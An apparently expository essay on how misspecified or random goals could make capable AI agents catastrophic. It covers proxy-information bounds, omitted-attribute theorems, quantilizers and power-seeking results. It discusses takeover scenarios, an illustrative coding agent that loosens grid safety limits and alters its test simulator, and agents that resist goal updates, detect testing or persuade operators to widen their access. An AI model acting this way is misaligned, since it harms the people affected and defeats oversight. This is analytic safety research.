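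A random goal leads to the orthogonal value in the long run, but if the agent needs time to get there, a designer who cares mainly about the near future loses less. Suppose that in the gridworld people have already reached the designer's favourite square, so the baseline value is about 9.6. An agent with a random goal takes the world by the shortest route to some square at least 16 steps away. The destination is unrelated to the designer's preferences, but the route starts at the designer's favourite square and the early steps count most. The designer therefore gets about 3.8, which makes the agent about 0.6-catastrophic. If each turn counted for 99% as much as the one before, the degree would rise to 0.98 or more.

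An agent can also leave people with the baseline value even if its utility function contains no information about what they want. For example, it would switch off at once if its utility function gave that the highest value. The present world already suits people, so any goal that happens to leave it alone is good for them.

### When would the agent leave people alone?

The count with 300 facts assumed that the agent cares about all of them. Suppose instead that its utility function depends on only five facts, picked at random, and that it leaves everything else as it is. Its favourite world then breaks at least one of the 20 vital facts only about 16% of the time, instead of practically always. In the other 84% of cases, the outcome for people depends on whether the agent can use the rest of the world to make its five facts the way it wants them. An agent that needs energy may take apart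 things it doesn't care about, as the agent that wanted decimals of pi took apart the forest.

The agent may also value people for their own sake. Suppose its utility function adds up 1,000 features of the world, with weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and one of the features is how well people's lives go. If each feature grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, the agent spends everything on the feature with the best return, and the chance that this feature is people's welfare is about one in 1,000. If returns diminish, the agent spreads its resources over everything it values. With logarithmic returns, people get a share about half of the time, and that share averages around one part in 500. If the agent controlled a galaxy's resources, this would be enough for people to live very comfortably. In the other half of cases, the weight on people's welfare is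 negative, and the agent prefers their lives to go as badly as possible.

Thorstad makes this point about agents with several goals, and it suggests that fewer random utility functions would be deadly. But this depends on "how well people's lives go" being one of the 1,000 features. If human value is complex, a random short program is much more likely to measure something like the number of warm objects of a certain size than people's welfare. An agent that values such objects might keep people alive because they are such objects, or replace them with others that take fewer resources.

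A little concern for people could be enough to save them if sparing them took few resources. The Earth has about a 333,000th of the mass of the Sun, so an agent that wants as much matter as possible gives up only about 0.0003% of the solar system's matter by leaving the Earth alone. It must also let some sunlight through, but the Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An agent that values people's survival at more than this small share of its goal will spare them. For its other goals to quickly swamp this concern, its utility function would have to be extremely lopsided. An agent that gives people no weight would still take the Earth, because even 0.0003% more matter increases its utility.

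The agent might also refrain from harming people because they are useful to it or able to fight back. Perfect knowledge doesn't settle whether either reason is enough, but the agent would know exactly how useful people are as workers and how likely an attack on them is to succeed. An agent that fears losing might avoid a fight that a perfectly informed agent knows it would win.

Goals that need few resources seem safer, but an agent might still disempower everyone to make success slightly more likely. Suppose the agent wants a certain pattern to stay on a computer disk for 100 years. It doesn't need to keep checking the disk, because it knows what is there. But perfect knowledge doesn't remove chance, and somebody might still trip over the cable. If disempowering everyone raised the pattern's chance of survival from 99.9999% to 99.99991%, an exact maximiser would do it, unless another plan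 worked even better. For example, it might instead send a few copies of the disk into orbit and then leave people alone.

An agent that cares only about a planet orbiting another star places no value on what happens on Earth itself. A small probe may be all it needs if it wants one particular arrangement of stones on that planet. But if it wants as many stones as possible arranged in rows, Earth is the nearest source of material for building probes, and our survival depends on whether the benefit of the extra probes would outweigh the loss from delaying to mine it.

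## How much must a utility function say about human values to be safe?

Designers write goals down or train them from examples rather than choosing them at random. The result is a *proxy*, a utility function meant to stand in for human values that matches them only in part. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an electricity company whose superintelligent coding agent maintains the software for the grid. The company rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to prevent damage when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the company at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

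This goal was far from random, since fewer outages were part of what the company wanted. The company could have ruled out both tricks if it had thought of them. But a perfectly informed agent finds the best plan that nobody has ruled out, and there are too many possible plans to list in advance.

### The specification theorem

Suppose a designer wants an agent to fetch food from one of ten warehouses. Each warehouse holds 1,000 crates, one with food and 999 with poison. Only one warehouse will be open, and the designer has to score every crate beforehand without knowing which one. The agent will know, and it will take the highest-scoring crate it can reach.

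Picking out one crate in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the right crate in all ten warehouses takes about 100 bits. If the designer accepts getting food only half of the time, marking the right crate in five warehouses takes about 50 bits, and no coding scheme can reduce this below about 40 bits.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As before, $r^*$ is the true reward, here between −1 and 1 for each outcome, and $\hat r$ is the proxy. They count an average true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$ as catastrophic. A perfectly informed agent that maximises the proxy can reach the threshold only if

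$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;\, d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}\big(\overline V+\tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\big)\Big)$$

The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the proxy and the true reward, the number of bits that one carries about the other. If the designer sends a message of fixed length and the agent builds its proxy from that message alone, the message must be at least that many bits long.

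On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the *attainability* of an outcome $o$, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring $o$ about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Each crate has an attainability of 1/10, so the first factor is 10, the number of warehouses the designer has to plan for.

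The second factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Here it is roughly the cost of pointing to a good outcome often enough. $\overline V$ is the primordial value, the average true reward from a random goal, and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward. (The proof needs the extra $\overline\sigma/2$ as a margin because rewards can be negative.) Writing $q$ for $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$, the second factor is

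$$V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and $q = 0.001$, this comes to about 4 bits. The total then depends on attainability:

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits |
| One in a thousand | 4,000 bits (500 bytes) |
| One in a million | 4 million bits (half a megabyte) |
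| One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits (500 gigabytes) |

A company could easily supply half a megabyte of information about human preferences, which is about as much as the text of a novel. Five hundred gigabytes would be harder to supply. Suppose the company trains its proxy on people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and selects the pairs without regard to what people want. Each choice then supplies at most one bit, so the company would need about 500 choices from every person on Earth.

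The alarming figures come almost entirely from low attainability. If random goals were a thousand times worse, so that $q$ was one in a million, the second factor would rise only from 4 bits to 9, whereas a thousandfold drop in attainability multiplies the whole bound by a thousand. Nobody has measured the attainability of real outcomes. For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The first figure is probably too high, because pointing to a good outcome can take much less information than describing it in full. For example, ten bits are enough to pick out the crate of food in a warehouse of a thousand crates, however much data a full description of that crate would take.

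A proxy can meet the bound and still be dangerous. For example, $\hat r = -r^*$ carries complete information about the true reward, since changing its sign recovers $r^*$, but it is the goal of a perfectly malicious agent.

The theorem has two important conditions, and both are doubtful. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing how good one outcome is gives no hint about any other. The second is that what the agent can reach is unrelated to what the designer wants. This one is doubtful because people tend to keep things they want, such as food, in warehouses they can open.

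### One wrong number

Counting bits ignores where a proxy goes wrong. Cross and colleagues look instead at the share of possible states to which the proxy gives the wrong value. They define an *optimiser* as a procedure that starts with a probability distribution $p$ over states and shifts it towards states that a value function $g$ rates highly. A number $k$ measures its power. At $k=0$ the distribution stays as it was. As $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit practically all the probability is on states with values as close as you like to the highest. One example is

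$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

The exact maximiser with perfect knowledge is the limiting case.

The proxy for the machine with two railway switches had the right values for three settings but assigned a value of 1 to the fourth, which crashes the trains. If all four settings start out equally likely, the probability of a crash rises with this optimiser's strength $k$, from 25% (chance) at $k=0$ to 31% at $k=1$, 70% at $k=10$ and over 99% at $k=50$.

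The railway illustrates a theorem about finite worlds. Suppose people rate every state from 0 to 1, don't rate all states equally, and rate none of them a perfect 1. Then a proxy that leads to the worst state of all exists if, and only if, the permitted error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. In other words, one error is enough. The proof copies the human values and changes the worst state's value to 1. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still lead to the worst.

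If people rate some states as perfect, a proxy that favors the worst state must be wrong about all of those as well. With $m$ perfect states, and at least three different utility values in all, such a proxy is possible only if the permitted error rate is at least $(m+1)/|X|$. People who would be perfectly happy with half of all possible states could therefore tolerate a very inaccurate proxy. This protection doesn't exist in a continuous world, because a proxy with a narrow enough spike at the worst state can pass any test that only limits how often it is badly wrong.

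Catastrophic proxies may still be rare, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to suit people well. Estimating how often training would produce a catastrophic proxy requires a probability distribution over proxies. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but note that the estimate could then be almost anything, depending on the programming language.

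In a rough model where errors are purely random, the risk of a crash rises with the number of errors. Suppose a quarter of the 1,024 settings cause a crash and people rate the best setting 0.9. If one setting, picked at random, gets a random score between 0 and 1, the machine causes a crash about 2.5% of the time, because the score has a 10% chance of beating 0.9 and the setting has a 25% chance of being a bad one. If 100 settings get random scores, at least one almost certainly beats 0.9, and the chance of a crash rises to about 25%.

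In the world of 300 yes-or-no facts, an error rate of one in a billion still leaves about $2\times10^{81}$ states with wrong scores. If the errors were independent, the agent's highest-scoring state would almost certainly be one of these, and people could survive in only about one in a million of them. Real errors would be less scattered, since a proxy that is right about one state is usually right about similar ones. How much this helps depends on whether the errors cluster in states that the agent can reach and scores highly.

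### Leaving something out

A proxy can also be right about everything it includes but leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes that people value. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

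They apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, and no attribute can fall below 0. The robot then ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1.

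The result depends on the assumption that every attribute uses resources that could go to something else. This isn't always true. For example, the pi agent left the forest standing because felling it would have yielded too little energy.

The loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the world allows only combinations with $2^x+2^y\le 20$. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty cannot fall below 0, the robot reaches a happiness of about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, an exact maximiser would push it to that limit to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would be about −5.7.

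Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually end up at or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes. This holds exactly when the problem satisfies a condition they call compactness. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

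Neth has two objections. First, omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough to leave people worse off. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and beauty cannot go below 0, the robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off. Second, compactness rules out every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a robot could still do great harm within such a limit.

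Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, a robot that pursues the proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than they were. The condition assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove, but people can check it one attribute at a time. Oxygen plainly satisfies it, because nothing would make up for an atmosphere without any, but the diversity of videos on a website might not. Like the theorem it is meant to improve, the condition does not show how soon the harm would come.

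Including every attribute would not be enough either. Neth points out that a proxy might include them all but weigh them wrongly, and Cross and colleagues have studied such proxies. In their example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. One such proxy leads it to spend the whole budget on serving as many meals as possible, with no satisfaction at all. More generally, there are states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the range of possible states is bounded and people would find one of these states terrible, some proxy that values all the right attributes leads to it.

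The designer doesn't have to supply all the information at the start. Someone who could wait to see which warehouse was open would need 10 bits instead of 100. The specification theorem covers only goals fixed in advance, and Marklund and colleagues think an agent should do better if the designer keeps updating its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can bring steady improvement if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. But an agent that expects an update to leave it worse off has a reason to prevent it. The designer also has to notice that things are getting worse, and Neth thinks this will be hard when nobody can measure the attributes that suffer.

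### Do real values generalise?

Nobody's values are independent across outcomes. Anyone who would hate one future in which everybody starves would hate other such futures too. Treating values as independent can make the minimum far too high. Suppose somebody will toss a coin 20 times and nobody cares about the results. Each outcome includes those results, so no agent can bring about a particular outcome with a probability above about one in a million. With the same threshold and $q$ as before, the theorem then requires at least four million bits.

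Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups, and the agent knows which outcome belongs to which group. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same except that it uses the attainability of a group, which is the highest probability with which an informed agent could reach some outcome in the group. If each group contains outcomes that differ only in the coin tosses, the tosses no longer affect the bound.

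Whether grouping helps depends on whether the groups span warehouses. Suppose the crates stand on pallets, and everything on a pallet has the same contents. Each pallet is in a single warehouse, so its attainability is still 1/10 and the designer still has to plan for ten warehouses. Now suppose instead that food crates are red in every warehouse. The red crates form one group, and the agent can always reach one of them, so the first factor drops from 10 to 1 and "take a red crate" works in every warehouse.

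Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem for their coding agent. They consider environments without chance and assume that whenever one outcome in a group is attainable, so are the others. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the first factor stays in the millions or billions. This assumption holds for the pallets but not for the red crates, and much of what people care about resembles the red crates. Everybody could have enough to eat in countless different ways, and a powerful agent with perfect knowledge could nearly always achieve one of them. If all such outcomes formed one group, its attainability would be close to 1, and with the same threshold and $q$ the theorem would require only about 4 bits.

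A safe goal may still be hard to write, even though this figure is low. The second theorem assumes the groups are given, so the figure excludes the bits needed to describe them. If human value is complex, most of the information may be needed to specify which outcomes belong in the good group. Mistakes in the grouping can be fatal. If one crate of poison is red and scores slightly higher than the food, an exact maximiser takes the poison. Whether a trained network would group outcomes as people do is an empirical question.

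One group of safe utility functions is very easy to describe: those that make the agent switch itself off at once. Specifying this goal takes no information about human values. This does not contradict the specification theorem, because the theorem's first condition implies that outcomes with the agent off are no better on average than any others, but in the real world they are about as good as having no agent. The designer has to supply information about human values only if the agent is also supposed to do something useful.

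## What changes when the agent's knowledge is limited?

No real agent knows the true probability of every outcome. A simple way to model the difference is to suppose that an agent with a random goal tries to rearrange the world and succeeds with probability $a$. If it succeeds, people get the orthogonal value. If it fails, it leaves things as they were and people get the baseline value. Its expected performance is

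$$V = a\,V^{\perp} + (1-a)\,V^{\emptyset}$$

which is catastrophic to degree $a$ on the scale of Marklund and colleagues. An agent that succeeds one time in ten is therefore 0.1-catastrophic.

A small gain in knowledge can raise $a$ a lot. Suppose the agent's plan has 20 steps and a single wrong prediction ruins it. An agent that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time completes the plan with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The probability rises to 36% at 95% accuracy and 82% at 99%. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% therefore triples the risk.

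The model also allows only one attempt. If nobody reacts to a harmless failure, the agent with a 12% chance can try again, and its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is about 73%. If people notice the first failure and switch the agent off, its overall chance stays at 12%.

### Failure can do damage

Marklund and colleagues expect incompetence to be mostly harmless. They argue that if the electricity company's coding agent took random actions, it would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because even writing a change that the company accepts would take considerable skill. But this protection depends on someone checking the changes. If the agent could edit the running software directly, random changes might well cause blackouts.

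To include accidents in the model, suppose that a fraction $b$ of attempts end in one, and that people lose a share $d$ of the gap between the baseline and orthogonal values in each accident. The agent is then catastrophic to degree $a + bd$. With $a$ at 5%, $b$ at 50% and $d$ at 0.2, the degree is 0.15, and accidents account for two thirds of it. If accidents are as bad as success, the agent's ignorance protects people only when it leads the agent to do little.

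An agent can also be wrong about its chances of success. Say it gets a utility of 0.4 by leaving people alone, 1 if it takes over and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 40%. It has 100 possible plans, each with a true chance of 20%, and its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The most promising of the 100 plans will typically seem to have a chance of about 45%. An agent that trusts this estimate will try to take over and probably fail, whereas a perfectly informed agent would have left people alone. An agent that understood how unreliable its estimates were would lower this one.

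Uncertainty can cause problems even when an agent isn't overconfident. With limited knowledge, Bostrom's paperclip agent is never quite certain how many paperclips it has made, so it may always benefit from counting them again and from having the resources to do so.

### Goldilocks' Law

An agent's ignorance sometimes protects people, so a designer might limit the agent on purpose. Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about this, called *Goldilocks' Law*, in their earlier paper on consequentialist objectives.

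Their agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. Let $P_0$ pick one of these at random. The agent chooses its own probabilities $P$ by maximising

$$\lambda \sum_{\pi} P(\pi)\,\hat f(\pi) \;-\; d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$ in the true environment. The second term is a penalty for departing from $P_0$, and the strength parameter $\lambda$ determines how much proxy reward counts against it. The solution is

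$$P_\lambda(\pi) \;\propto\; P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the agent follows $P_0$. As $\lambda$ grows, it shifts probability towards the policies with the highest proxy reward, much like the optimiser at the railway junction. It can never choose a policy that has zero probability under $P_0$.

Suppose a robot has a million motor programs that all look alike to its designer. Of these, 899,999 make it lie on the floor, which is worth 0 to the designer and scores 0 on the proxy. Another 100,000 make it tidy the room, which is worth 1 and scores 1. The last program causes a disaster worth −1,000 but scores 2.

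| Strength λ | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 in 7,200 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 in 720 | −0.46 |
| 10 | 18% | −180 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | −1,000 |

The best setting is about 3. At that setting, the robot's choice differs from a random one by only about 1.4 bits, whereas picking out one program in a million takes about 20 bits. This robot knows exactly what every program does, but the penalty lets it use very little of that knowledge.

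According to the theorem, however small the limit on the bits of information the proxy can carry about the true reward, there is some proxy within that limit and some $\lambda$ above 0 for which the agent does better on average than the best uninformed policy. Marklund and colleagues treat that policy's value as how well off the designer is before deploying any AI. The main condition is a nonzero probability that the policies $P_0$ picks from differ in true reward.

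The proof builds its proxy from a faint copy of the true reward, $\eta r^*$, plus random noise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0, the average true reward starts to climb at the rate

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi\sim P_0}\big(f^*(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

where $f^*(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of policy $\pi$. This rate is positive if some policies are better than others, so a small enough $\lambda$ must help.

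But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right $\lambda$, how large the gain is, or whether a designer's existing proxy is good enough. In the robot example, a designer who didn't know about the disaster would have no reason to choose 3 over 5. The theorem also doesn't help with a random utility function, which is unrelated to the true reward, so $\eta$ is 0 and the value doesn't start to climb.

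Developers already use limits of this kind. When training a language model with rewards, they often penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both practices as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. The comparison is loose because the starting model, unlike an uninformed policy, already contains a great deal of information about the world and people.

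### Quantilizers

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting an agent with a related design, the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $P$ over actions that people trust. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so for any kind of harm

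$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{harm}]$$

Suppose the robot with a million programs is a quantilizer with $q$ at 10%. It picks from 99,999 tidying programs and the one that causes the disaster. The average true value of its pick is 0.99, higher than any setting of $\lambda$ achieves. With $q$ at 0.1%, the average falls to just below 0. With $q$ at one in a million, the robot is an exact maximiser and always causes the disaster.

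Unlike Goldilocks' Law, the guarantee also covers random utility functions. The earlier robot, with 990,000 harmless programs and 10,000 ruinous ones, almost always chose a ruinous program when it maximised a random utility function exactly. As a quantilizer with $q$ at 10%, it would choose one about 5% of the time on average and never more than 10%. It would be useless, but its perfect knowledge would do little harm.

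The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. This is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But the method needs a trusted base distribution, and it is unclear where one would come from. Random button presses in a chemical plant, for example, would be an unsafe one. Somebody also has to choose $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold of its quantilising agent as given and leaves open how the agent could adjust it by itself.

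The guarantee also weakens as the agent makes more choices. If it makes five in a row with $q$ at 10% each time, a ruinous sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that optimising less strongly would not be worthwhile, because it would weaken all of an agent's planning.

### Agents that are not optimal

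Most of the theorems about power-seeking in Markov decision processes assume that the agent is optimal and knows its environment perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a version that needs neither assumption.

They consider any decision procedure that takes some settings $\theta$, such as a reward function, and chooses outcomes with certain probabilities. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the settings such that

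$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta) > p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

Whenever the procedure is more likely to choose $A$ than $B$, rearranging its settings in this way makes it more likely to choose $B$ than $A$. The swapping argument then works as before, so at least as many rearrangements of any settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. If there are $n$ such rearrangements and they never produce the same settings twice, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$.

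A player in *Montezuma's Revenge* can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose a learning algorithm starts with no information about the reward for each action. It tries actions for a while, partly at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. It may never have tried the best action, so it is neither fully informed nor always optimal. But if it tends to go down under some rewards, swapping the rewards for going down and jumping makes it tend to jump instead. The same is true of the other three actions. So at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards make it favor some other action as make it favor going down. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* treats quantilizers in a similar way, so settling for a good enough action doesn't by itself remove the tendency.

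The definition is so broad that it covers procedures with no goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die if the number is 1 and survive otherwise. Most of these six settings favour survival only because somebody assigned five of them to it. If they had assigned five to death instead, the same theorem would show that most settings favour death. To apply the theorem to a real system, we need to know how the system's settings affect what it does and which settings people are likely to choose.

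In their main application, Turner and Tadepalli consider whether trained agents would leave the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. As in Turner's thesis, the reward depends on which items the agent is carrying at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to find its way out. It stays in the first room however the items are rewarded, which means it isn't retargetable away from that room.

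The first room contains a key, and a better algorithm could also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If an agent trained by this algorithm stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore can probably explore the whole level, so it has even more item combinations to choose from and should be even more retargetable. This is a semi-formal argument about what these algorithms would do, not an experiment.

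On this account, ignorance suppresses an agent's tendency to seek power only while the agent can't find the way out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train agents for many tasks. They also say their results are less worrying for systems whose settings change only their immediate actions, not the final outcomes.

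### Does a mistaken agent keep its goal?

An agent that makes mistakes might accidentally change its own goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. Each agent earns a utility between 0 and 1 per step and discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$. Earlier work had shown that the ability to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, which would not adopt a change that made its present goal harder to achieve.

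Tětek and colleagues compare several ways of falling short of perfect rationality. If an agent's choices can be worse than the best ones by up to $\epsilon$, then after $t$ steps it may be losing as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

of the value it could still have obtained. If it optimises exactly but has beliefs about the environment with an error of up to $\epsilon$, the most it can lose is

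$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

which doesn't depend on $t$.

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent can get at most 10. The loss from mistaken beliefs is at most about 1.7, however long the agent runs. The loss from imperfect optimisation starts at no more than 0.01, but it can reach about 1 by step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. This is because an agent that overlooks losses of 0.01 may accept a change today that will make it lose everything from step 67 onwards, since that loss is less than 0.01 when discounted to the present. A more impatient agent can deteriorate even faster. By contrast, an agent with mistaken beliefs that optimises exactly never accepts a change that looks worse to it.

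These are worst cases that assume the agent can rewrite itself however it likes and nobody corrects it. They don't show how a typical agent would fare.

The formulas measure loss by the agent's original goal. If that goal was random, people gain little when the agent drifts to another goal equally unrelated to their values. The result about beliefs matters more here because it suggests that ignorance alone doesn't change an agent's goal. An agent that is harmless because it knows too little may still have the same goal when it knows more.

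### Does ignorance last?

An agent with limited knowledge usually has a reason to learn. For example, a boatman passing five landings in thick fog may know what he likes but not what each landing offers. If the landings' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, stopping at any of them gives him 0.5 on average. With a chart showing what each landing offers, he could pick the best of the five and get 5/6 on average, so he would give up as much as a third of a unit of utility for the chart.

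Limited knowledge makes open options valuable to the agent itself if it expects to learn something before it has to choose. The boatman, for example, also has a reason not to stop yet if somebody downstream might sell him a chart. In this respect, an agent with limited knowledge may seek power more deliberately than one that knows everything.

Developers want well-informed agents too, because informed agents are more useful. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, go further and argue that no agent can handle a wide range of long tasks without having learned an accurate model of its environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

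- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment, and its policy involves no chance.
- The agent accepts goals on request, such as "reach this state and then that one". For every goal with up to $n$ parts, where $n$ is greater than 1, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

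Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then work out the probability $P$ of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, we give the agent a series of either-or goals and observe which half of each it pursues. Similarly, we could let a gambler bet either that a coin will land heads at most 30 times in 100 flips or that it will land heads more often. A competent gambler picks the likelier option, so we can find out how biased the coin is by varying the number 30.

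If $P$ is 50% and $\delta$ is 10%, the procedure estimates the probability to within about 10 percentage points using goals with 51 parts, and to within about 1 using goals with 5,001 parts. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

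The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only fully observed environments, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partly hidden ones. Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for myopic agents, which care only about the state immediately after their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

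An agent with one random goal isn't a general agent in this sense. It may need to know only what bears on that goal. For example, an agent that wants to be switched off needs to know little more than where the switch is. The theorem applies more naturally to systems trained to follow many different instructions. If such a system also had a random goal of its own, it could use the same knowledge to pursue that goal, and it might know enough to recognise when people were testing it.

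General agents can still be badly wrong about rare events. With $\delta$ at 10% and goals of up to 101 parts, the theorem allows an error of almost half a percentage point for an event with a true probability of 0.1%, which is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore know its environment well enough to carry out long plans and still badly misjudge the chance of an explosion.

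### Knowledge, computation and action

Limited knowledge is easy to confuse with limited computing power or a restrictive decision rule. More observations wouldn't help the agent that wanted the universe's SHA512 hash to be zero, because it is limited by computation. More computing power would help agents with easier goals. A quantilizer may know the best plan and have worked it out in full, but its decision rule seldom lets it choose that plan. The distinction matters because, in Tětek and colleagues' analysis, imperfect optimisation could make losses grow over time, but mistaken beliefs could not.

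A designer can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that uses only outcomes within a fixed time. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback on whether each step looked like a good idea, kept language-model agents from learning multi-step tricks for earning undeserved reward. A short horizon need not hurt performance on short tasks, but it rules out much of what people want from such agents, such as curing a disease, which takes years.

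Finally, an agent may know exactly what to do and have no way to do it, like the machine that can only move chess pieces. Limits on action are the easiest to check, because people can list what a machine is connected to without understanding its goal. But these limits are hard to rely on if the agent has perfect knowledge and any contact with people. A machine that can only send text to one operator would know which message, if any, would persuade the operator to connect it to something else.

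## Does training give a system anything like a random utility function?

Marklund and colleagues take their humanoid robot's goal from a network of random numbers and assume its knowledge. Companies that build AI systems instead start with a single network of random numbers and train it, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). They run the network on an example, measure how bad the output is, adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The untrained network has no goals or knowledge, and any it later acquires come from these same adjustments.

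Training that teaches a system enough to be dangerous also affects what it wants, so the system's goal is not an independent draw. Language models, for example, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, and much of that text is about what people want. But a goal can contain a lot of information about human values and still be bad. People disagree about which parts of a system's goal training does not determine, and what determines those parts instead.

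### Thorstad's old lady

Turner's theorems show that "most" reward functions favour staying on, where "most" means most ways of rearranging an agent's values. Thorstad argues that we can learn little from these rearrangements about what an actual agent will do. Suppose an agent at Turner's junction values shutdown at 3, and nothing in either room at more than 2. It will shut down because it acts on the values it has, even though swapping the 3 with a value from one of the rooms would make it enter that room.

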